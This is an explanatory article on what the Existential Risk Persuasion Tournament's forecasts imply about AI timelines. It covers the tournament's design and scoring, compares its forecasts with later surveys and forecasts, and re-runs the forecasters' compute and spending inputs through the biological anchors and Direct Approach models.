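# What the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts imply about AI timelines

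## The tournament and its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022. FRI asked 169 participants how likely AI, disease, nuclear war and other causes were to kill a large part of humanity or all of it, and also asked dozens of questions about nearer-term developments. Eighty participants were superforecasters, people who had accurately forecast short-run questions in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting programme. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

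Some of the questions were relevant to AI timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a given level. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects those forecasts, compares them with other estimates and summarises the arguments that participants gave for them. Rose Hadshar wrote the post with FRI for the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It came out in July 2023, but participants had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

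### Four stages and a prize for persuasion

Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, described the procedure in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024. Each participant first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put the superforecasters on teams together, and the experts on separate teams that mixed all the fields, and asked everyone to revise. In the third stage, it merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

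Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also got a random selection from 45 other questions and could volunteer to answer more, which would explain why fewer than half of the superforecasters answered either of the questions on timelines.

The word "persuasion" in the name refers to the written reasons, for which FRI gave prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design proposal from before the tournament, suggested a way to measure how good a reason is. Suppose a reader gives an event probability p, then reads a rationale and moves by Δ. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rationale's score is the average, over all its readers, of

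(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

A reader who moves from 40% to 60% on something that does happen adds 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 to the writer's score. If it doesn't happen, the same shift subtracts 0.20. The scoring was meant to reward people for moving others toward the truth and to penalize them for being persuasive but wrong.

The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours of work a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Another commenter quoted the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert figures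 therefore come from people who stayed to the end and were unusually likely to have already encountered the case for AI risk.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy, usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Forecasts about 2050 or 2100 can't be scored this way yet, and a payment seventy years away would do little to motivate forecasters. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

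*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organiser recruits people with strong track records and splits them into two teams that work independently. Each person then predicts the other team's median forecast. If f is that prediction and m is the other team's actual median, the prize is inversely proportional to (f − m)². The organiser can compute this as soon as both teams have submitted, so feedback takes days. The 2022 proposal called for "shadowing" every slow question in this way, with forecasters giving both their own answer and a prediction of the other team's.

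Such a scheme might produce nothing better than a guess about the crowd's prejudices. The paper gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The prize is the same whichever answer they agree on, and all three outcomes are stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

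Now suppose that Anna always studies the question carefully, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the game does. A lazy answer can no longer match everybody's, so they can win only by studying the question carefully too. This also assumes that careful people expect other careful people to reach the same answer. That assumption may be tolerable for pandemic deaths, but it looks shaky for AI timelines, since the superforecasters and experts in the XPT spent months on the same arguments and their forecasts still ended up far apart.

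Karger and colleagues list other ways the method can fail and suggest remedies. A forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to copy the bias, so the method depends on choosing people known to be well calibrated. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information they think the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To discourage laziness, they suggest making contributions to team discussion visible and having outside judges assess the written reasons.

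Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. In the paper's first study, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. In the second, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. But researchers can test accuracy only on questions that resolve, and the ones tested here resolved soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, but said that nobody knew whether they would. They also acknowledged that two teams can agree because they share a mistake, in which case both would still be rewarded.

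### The two questions

The first of the two direct questions on timelines, the advanced AI question, asked for a date. When would the first unified AI system that meets four tests be "trained, tested, and publicly known of"? The system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges are actively trying to tell the machine from a human;
- answer questions with high competency across diverse fields of expertise;
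- show high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

For the second question, forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate on AI risk. AGI is, loosely, AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability. Because the term has no agreed test, the question relies on one well-informed person's judgement.

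| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain (AI) experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

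Each participant gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for the date, and the table shows the group's median for each. The range "2035–2120" therefore reflects how unsure a typical superforecaster was, not how much superforecasters disagreed with one another. The typical superforecaster saw a 5% chance of advanced AI before 2035, while the typical AI expert saw a 5% chance of it before 2029.

The 14 years between the two medians are a modest disagreement compared with these wide ranges. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was struck by how much the groups agreed, since both expected fast progress even though they differed sharply on whether it was dangerous. The Bostrom figures for 2100 are consistent with that, at 75% for the superforecasters and 87% for the domain experts. The gap is much larger in relative terms for 2030, where the domain experts' probability was nine times the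 superforecasters'.

Superforecasters also seem to have read the two questions as describing different things. They gave even odds that a system would meet the four tests by 2060, but only about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Hadshar infers that they saw the four tests as the lower bar. The gap was much smaller for domain experts, whose median date for meeting the tests was 2046 and who gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050.

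The expert forecasts deserve little weight. Only nine AI specialists answered the question about dates, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. The median of five answers is the middle one, so the 9% for 2030 is effectively one person's forecast. The "all experts" column is larger because it adds specialists in nuclear weapons or disease, who have no particular expertise in when AI will pass a Turing test.

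The same caution applies to the figures on convergence. Discussion apparently drew superforecasters together and domain experts apart. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' estimates fell by 38% on the advanced AI question and 42% on the Bostrom question, while that of domain experts' estimates rose by 35% and 207% (roughly tripling). With five people, though, one participant changing their mind can produce a swing of that size. Karger said in the interview that FRI didn't have enough data on the shorter-run questions to compare the start of the tournament with the end, which he called a flaw. The superforecasters' convergence is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting others' forecasts, and some of them may have just moved toward the middle.

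### What the teams argued

Hadshar collected the main arguments from each team's summary of its discussion. The most common argument for an early date was recent progress in AI, including language models such as GPT-3, image generators and DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could handle many kinds of task. A few forecasters on one team put their median within a decade on this basis. Their teammates replied that they were giving too much weight to a year or two of impressive releases, when people had been working on AI for about 75 years and had predicted success too early for much of that time.

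Both sides could cite a track record. Forecasts of general AI had mostly set its arrival too early. One team cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as an example of such optimism, and another mentioned his earlier claims that AGI was close. But forecasts of particular milestones had lately set their dates too late. One team tried to reconcile the two records by saying that progress in separate domains isn't the same as AGI. That is true, but it helps less with the advanced AI question, which consists of particular milestones.

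A second dispute was over scaling, the idea that existing methods will keep improving predictably with more computing power and data. If the idea holds, no new theory is needed, and one team remarked that its growing popularity had made short timelines more credible. Doubters expected deep learning to run into limits that only a breakthrough could overcome, and the timing of a breakthrough is unpredictable. They added that most human behaviour isn't digitised, so many tasks have no training data. Some also thought that spending on computing power couldn't keep rising at its recent rate. One team compared progress to an S-shaped curve, since you can't tell during the steep part when it will flatten. That's a fair point, but it supports a wide range of dates better than it supports a late one, because the curve might not flatten for decades.

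The argument most specific to the question was that passing four tests is harder than passing one. A single system had to pass all four, so the question couldn't resolve before every test had been passed, and it might resolve much later than that. Teams expected the question-answering and programming tests to be passed first. They also thought no laboratory was likely to aim for this particular set of skills, so resolution might have to wait for a much more capable system that could do all four as a by-product. Even then, someone would have to demonstrate it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and if researchers moved on to another game, the question might never resolve. Against this, one team cited Gato as evidence that a unified system was possible.

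Some forecasters disagreed about whom to trust. One team favored deferring to people who had studied the question at length, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of a weaker form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Others replied that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field and that Metaculus had also been optimistic about technology.

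The remaining arguments concerned outside events. War could halt research or set off an arms race. Governments might restrict AI if the public grew afraid of it, and hostile states or criminals might sabotage the systems. At least one forecaster gave "never" as the upper end of the range because they thought humanity had more than a 5% chance of dying out first. One team drew on Bostrom's work to argue that if we live in a simulation run by an AI, that AI may not let us build another. Another team listed convincing Bostrom as a separate obstacle. At the other extreme, one team's summary includes a forecast of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, so the median of 1% hides wide disagreement.

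### Where the two questions stand

Neither question had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute published its first review of the tournament's accuracy, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, written after July 2025. The review lists both among the questions to watch before 2030.

The review has results that bear on the second of the four tests, broad question answering, but none on the adversarial Turing test, the APPS problems or *Montezuma's Revenge*. By the time of the review, language models had scored much higher than participants expected on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Domain experts had given scores that high a 25% chance, and superforecasters had given them 7.2%. The models have met the question-answering test on any ordinary reading of "high competency".

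The question stays open if one model passes the Turing test and another learns the game. It also stays open if a single model could pass all four tests but nobody has run it on all four and published the results. FRI still counted the question as open at the time of the review, so it had not recognised any system as having passed all four. That recognition depends on testing and record-keeping as much as on ability, a problem the teams foresaw in 2022.

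The Bostrom question has a different weakness, which is that no benchmark result can resolve it because it depends entirely on what one philosopher is willing to affirm. FRI's listing implies that it had not counted any statement of his as an affirmation when it wrote the review. A single statement from him could change that, and the first of the question's three deadlines is 2030.

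## How the dates compare with the forecasters' survey answers and with other estimates

The tournament asked about general AI indirectly, through four tests in one question and one philosopher's opinion in the other. Afterwards, FRI asked participants about it directly in a survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Seventy-eight superforecasters and up to 59 experts, 23 of them AI specialists, answered the questions on timelines. Unlike the tournament, the survey included no reward for accuracy and no discussion.

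The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that causes a comparably profound transformation. Its criterion for transformative AI was a year in which world real GDP exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a rebound from a crash doesn't count.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain (AI) experts |
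|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Survey: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Survey: 15% growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Number answering | 78 | 58–59 | 23 |
| Tournament: 15% growth by 2100 | 2.75% | 16.9% | 25% |
| Number answering | 34 | 10 | 5 |
| Tournament: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Tournament: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.9% | 86% | 87% |
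| Number answering | 26–31 | 12–14 | 5 |

Hadshar limited the tournament rows to people who also took the survey. Most survey respondents had not answered these questions in the tournament, though, so the two groups still match only loosely.

The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is much lower than their tournament answers would suggest. A straight line between their two Bostrom figures gives about 43% by that year, and they had put even odds on the four tests being passed by 2060. The AI experts' answers are inconsistent in the same way. They gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 20% chance of AGI by 2070.

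### Which answers really conflict

One pair of survey answers is contradictory on any reading. The superforecasters' median for transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, but their median for 15% growth by 2100 was 3%. The survey defines these as the same event, and the second question allows thirty more years for it. A coherent respondent must therefore give 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070. If every respondent did so, the median for 2100 would also be at least as high as the median for 2070.

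The superforecasters' discrepancy is small enough that a few careless answers could have caused it. The experts' discrepancy is larger, at 16% by 2070 against 10% by 2100, and the AI specialists' is larger still, at 15% against 5%. If the same 23 specialists answered both questions, at least 12 of them gave 15% or more for 2070 and at least 12 gave 5% or less for 2100. Those counts add up to 24, one more than the number of specialists, so at least one person did both.

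The most likely cause is that the label "transformative AI" made respondents think of AI, whereas the GDP question made them think of the history of economic growth, which includes no year of 15% growth for the whole world. Some respondents may have assumed that AI had to cause the growth in the question about transformative AI, but that would make the event narrower and the higher probability even harder to defend.

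The forecasters' probabilities also conflict with their answers to a question about whether they agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years", that is, by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance. Among experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. For these answers to be consistent, a quarter of the experts would have to reach 50% only in 2071 or 2072. More plausibly, people used "agree" loosely for something they considered a serious possibility, or had a weaker idea of AGI in mind when they weren't asked for a number.

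The survey's 13% differs from the tournament's Bostrom figures, but the two questions describe different things. Bostrom could affirm that AGI exists while it is still too expensive to replace most workers, or while robots still can't do most manual jobs.

The missing incentives and the lack of discussion might also have changed people's answers, but there is a rough check on that. FRI asked about 15% growth by 2100 in both the tournament and the survey, and the superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% to 3%. So the change of setting probably did little to them, and most of the gap on AGI comes from the wording. (The AI experts' fall from 25% to 5% on the same question is less informative, because the first figure comes from five people and the second from 23.)

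The survey's timing explains even less of the difference. ChatGPT came out while the survey was open, and if it influenced the answers, it should have made AGI seem closer, but the survey answers gave later dates than the tournament forecasts.

AI researchers have shown the same sensitivity to wording. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a 2023 survey of thousands of them. Their median date for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans was 2047. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, although an occupation is a bundle of tasks. FRI's definition of AGI requires full substitution for human labour, which is close to the "occupations" version, and that phrasing may tend to produce low probabilities.

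The survey also suggests that the groups disagreed partly about economics. The superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth by 2070 was less than a third of their median probability of AGI, while for the AI experts it was three quarters. A ratio of medians only roughly shows what individual forecasters believed, but the typical superforecaster seems to have thought that AI could replace human labour without making the world economy grow nearly that fast.

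### What others were predicting at the time

Hadshar set the tournament's forecasts beside several others, which differ in what they count as success.

| Forecast | What had to exist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | One system that passes four tests | 50% by 2060 |
| Metaculus, weaker question, October 2022 | A system that passes an easier set of tests | 50% by 2028 |
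| Metaculus, stronger question, October 2022 | A system that passes a harder set, including robotics | 50% by 2040 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | A system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Software with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 50% by 2050, later revised to 2040 |
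| Three surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2017–2019 | Roughly, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2060 to 2068 |

The comparison with Metaculus is the most useful. Hadshar ranks the tournament's four tests as harder than Metaculus's weaker question and easier than its stronger one, so superforecasters who agreed with the Metaculus community would have picked a date between its dates for those questions, 2028 and 2040. They picked 2060, twenty years after the community's date for the stronger question. Differences in definition can't explain that gap, because the tournament's easier tests should be passed sooner. 80,000 Hours treats the XPT and Metaculus definitions as the same, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it was.

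Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with very strong track records who have also spent a lot of time on AI. Its test is demanding, but it is a single test, and the group made its forecast after ChatGPT's release. These differences might explain some of the gap between its 31% by 2030 and the 5% that the typical superforecaster gave to advanced AI before 2035, but I doubt they explain most of it.

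 80,000 Hours points to selection instead, since people join a group like Samotsvety partly because they already think AI is important.

Cotra's dates are harder to use. She and FRI's survey both used the term "transformative AI", but she meant change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which could unfold over decades without the single year of 15% growth that the survey required. Comparing her 2040 date with the superforecasters' 3.8% by 2070 therefore exaggerates the disagreement. The researchers' milestone is stricter than Cotra's, as she pointed out, because AI that only complements human workers could be transformative. It is also much stricter than the four tests. The researchers and the superforecasters both gave dates around 2060, but the researchers expected far more to have happened by then.

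### Another group of superforecasters

In 2023 Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the earlier forecasting programme, had superforecasters review the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, three times the figure from FRI's survey.

ChatGPT's release alone is a weak explanation for the difference, since much of FRI's survey also took place after it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, however, and may have moved some people further. The reviewers had also just worked through a long argument that takes advanced AI seriously, but the XPT's superforecasters had spent months hearing similar arguments from experts. Selection may also have mattered if the people who took on the review were already interested in AI.

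Differences in wording may well explain this gap too. The same project's forecasters gave 80% to Carlsmith's premise that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith had given it 65%. Since one group's answers can range from 40% to 80% depending on the milestone, a gap between 13% and 40% across two groups doesn't need an unusual explanation. The 40% is also close to the 43% that the XPT superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question imply for 2070, so the 13% looks like the outlier.

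### How the estimates have moved since

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey wave from April and May 2026. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

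The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because those dates are conditional on agreement, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Their even-odds date, calculated from the quartiles the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published, falls in the late 2050s. Like the Bostrom question, this one is partly about what people will say. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* record that FRI revised its first report after a blogger objected to how it had framed an earlier question of this kind.

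By the same multiplication, LEAP's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters had given Bostrom's affirmation about 20% by 2050, and experts about 45%. The two groups' estimates have therefore converged, apparently almost entirely because the superforecasters' rose. The people and definitions differ between the surveys, but LEAP allows a more direct comparison because the same panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in nine months. Superforecasters now expect AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time to arrive in 2028, while experts expect it in 2030.

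Researchers' estimate also moved sharply, to 2047 in their 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than their answer the year before. Some of their nearer-term forecasts had already proved too cautious. In 2022, for example, they thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a later survey in which half of respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI characterises the respondents as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so their answers can't be taken to represent researchers generally.

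Metaculus forecasts have moved less steadily. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 on the weaker question, about 25 years earlier than the 2020 median. That date passed without the question resolving. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the question itself, had a median of October 2027 by the end of October 2025 and September 2027 by about mid-2026, only about a year earlier than the October 2022 median.

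The forecast for Metaculus's stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), moved from 2040 to April 2030, then later to June 2033 in late 2025, and earlier again to November 2030 around mid-2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that several prominent forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

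Those two were Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI qualifies if a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

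A much larger change came in November, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

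This depends heavily on extrapolating one company's rate of progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

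The gap between superforecasters and experts in general has narrowed, but both groups remain far from the forecasters who follow AI most closely. In 2022 the XPT superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the forecast on Metaculus's stronger question. In 2026 the LEAP superforecasters' date was about 17 years later, and later still once their 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century is included. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that a milestone demanding more skill than LEAP's will arrive before 2028. The median LEAP expert gave LEAP's milestone about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. But LEAP's panellists answered in the spring, six months before METR's report, and some may have changed their forecasts since.

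## Compute and spending forecasts, and the timelines they produce

FRI also asked about the inputs to AI progress, such as how much developers would spend on training and how fast computing would get cheaper. A timeline model can use such forecasts to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* does this with the biological anchors model, which Cotra published in 2020 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's median was 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median becomes about 2090, mostly because they expected spending on the largest training runs to grow very slowly.

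### The four questions

Compute is the calculation that goes into training an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The tournament had questions on:

- the most compute that anyone would put into one training run;
- the cost of the compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050;
- the lowest price, by the same dates, of enough widely used hardware to do a billion operations a second;
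- the factor by which training had become more efficient since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, by the end of 2024 and 2030, as measured on the ImageNet picture-recognition benchmark.

The cost question covers only the compute for a single run. Cotra estimated that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller trial runs, costs two to ten times as much as the final run. The timeline models don't need a separate forecast of total compute, because multiplying the cost of a run by FLOP per dollar gives that total.

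For each of the other three questions, Hadshar had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters but only 14 to 21 experts, five or six of whom were AI specialists.

### How the biological anchors model works

The model treats compute as the key bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI explains in its summary. It compares what developers can afford in a given year with what transformative AI would need:

affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

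required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ savings from better algorithms

Nobody knows how much computation training would require with 2020 methods, so Cotra's estimate, called the training requirements distribution, spreads probability over a very wide range of values. Its "anchors" are biological quantities: the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, the information in the genome and the processing power of the brain. The brain anchor gives three hypotheses, because a brain-sized network might need training examples that each last seconds, hours or years. Cotra gave all these hypotheses a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they are all far too low.

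The model's probability for a given year is the share of its distribution over compute requirements that developers can afford by then. For example, if they can pay for 10³⁰ FLOP and better algorithms have cut requirements a hundredfold since 2020, they can afford any requirement up to 10³² FLOP, as measured with 2020 algorithms.

This is the probability that the compute is affordable, which differs slightly from the probability that transformative AI exists. In guidance quoted by Hadshar, Cotra expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI over a few years, because missing datasets or safety testing could cause delays, and to underestimate it over many decades, because researchers might find another path. She used the model as a rough guide for the 10 to 50 years in between.

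| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10–70 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7–11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10¹⁷, later 3.8×10¹⁸ (2025) | 7×10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6×10¹⁷–1.5×10¹⁸ |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years |
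| Compute requirements halve every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5–3.4 years |

Some of these gaps come from the wording of the questions. The forecasters had to give a chip's retail price at launch, whereas Cotra's updated figure assumes that big companies pay a half to a third of the ordinary rate. Her 2022 update also assumed a newer chip with two to three times the performance per dollar, and that developers use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together, the three changes raised her figure almost tenfold.

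The algorithmic figures are even harder to compare. The tournament question covers one narrow task until 2030, while Cotra needed a rate for transformative AI until 2100. She started from the same kind of ImageNet data but assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built.

The disagreement over spending is more real. The forecasters' figure is almost thirty times smaller than Cotra's, and although it is for a year earlier, one year can't explain a gap that large.

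### Why the spending forecast matters most

If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050. The typical superforecaster's 95th-percentile forecast starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years, but still reaches only about $1 billion in 2050. Cotra expected a training run of that size by 2025.

Cotra's spending path rises toward a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For the United States, 1% of GDP comes to roughly $500 billion in 2050, about 1,700 times the superforecasters' figure. The difference in FLOP per dollar adds another factor of seven, using the 2020 price in her original model. Developers could therefore afford about 12,000 times as much compute in 2050 on Cotra's path as on the superforecasters'.

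Faster algorithmic progress should make up for much of this. If compute requirements halve every 1.6 years, they fall about 50,000-fold over 25 years, compared with between 140-fold and 5,800-fold at Cotra's rates. But the model caps the total algorithmic savings for each anchor. Once progress at the slower rate also reaches the cap, having reached it sooner makes no difference to compute requirements. With a cap of 100-fold, for instance, the superforecasters' rate would use up all the savings in 11 years.

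A robustness check by Hadshar suggests that the ceilings do have this effect. She lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years to allow for narrow benchmarks, as Cotra had. Without ceilings, that would raise the compute requirement in 2050 more than eightyfold, but the model's probabilities hardly changed. So the superforecasters' one optimistic forecast did little to bring their dates forward, while their pessimistic forecasts had nearly their full effect.

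### The dates that come out

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2080 or 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

FRI and Hadshar published two medians within a few days of each other, about 2080 in the post on timelines and about 2090 in the companion post on the model. The later date fits the model's other outputs better. The model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

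The "aggressive" row uses the optimistic end of every input, with low hardware prices, high spending and fast algorithmic progress. Hadshar treats the two extreme rows as equivalent to a 90% interval. But if the inputs vary at all independently, the chance that they all land at the same extreme is much lower than one in twenty, so the range is probably too wide. Even so, the aggressive row stays below Cotra's best guess. The experts' inputs gave similar results to the superforecasters', except that the experts' most aggressive inputs produced 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's best guess.

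### The same forecasts in a newer model

In May 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released its Direct Approach model. It also compares affordable compute with required compute, but estimates the latter from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a language model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach model in August.

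| | Epoch's defaults | Expert inputs | Superforecaster inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Median year | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Growth in spending again made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Hadshar gives Epoch's range as 0.21 to 0.65 in one table and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, both above the superforecasters' range. The model draws random samples, so its results vary slightly from run to run, and the results given here are averages of five runs.

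Changing models moved the superforecasters' implied date from about 2090 to 2065, even though they hadn't changed a single forecast.

### Why these are not the forecasters' own timelines

The superforecasters never estimated how much compute transformative AI would need. Both exercises took that number from someone else, and Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected the assumptions of Cotra's model. The survey's median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.8%, whereas the superforecasters' inputs produce 35% in Cotra's model and 53% in Epoch's. The survey's stricter definition explains some of that gap.

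A model that combines one group's spending forecasts with another person's compute requirements may also describe a future that neither believes in, because how much companies will spend depends on what they expect to get for the money. Someone who thought that a few billion dollars would buy transformative AI would also expect a company to spend it. One commenter on Hadshar's work said that forecasters who accepted a low compute requirement would probably have raised their spending forecasts too. Epoch's defaults extrapolate past trends, and Epoch's researchers say that the results don't represent their overall views.

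### Why the teams expected so little spending

Most of the low forecasts started from the cost of recent models and applied a modest multiplier. The teams believed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and one of them noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Forecasters with higher numbers started from what technology companies could afford, or what governments had spent on projects like the Manhattan Project, and assumed that AI spending would climb towards it.

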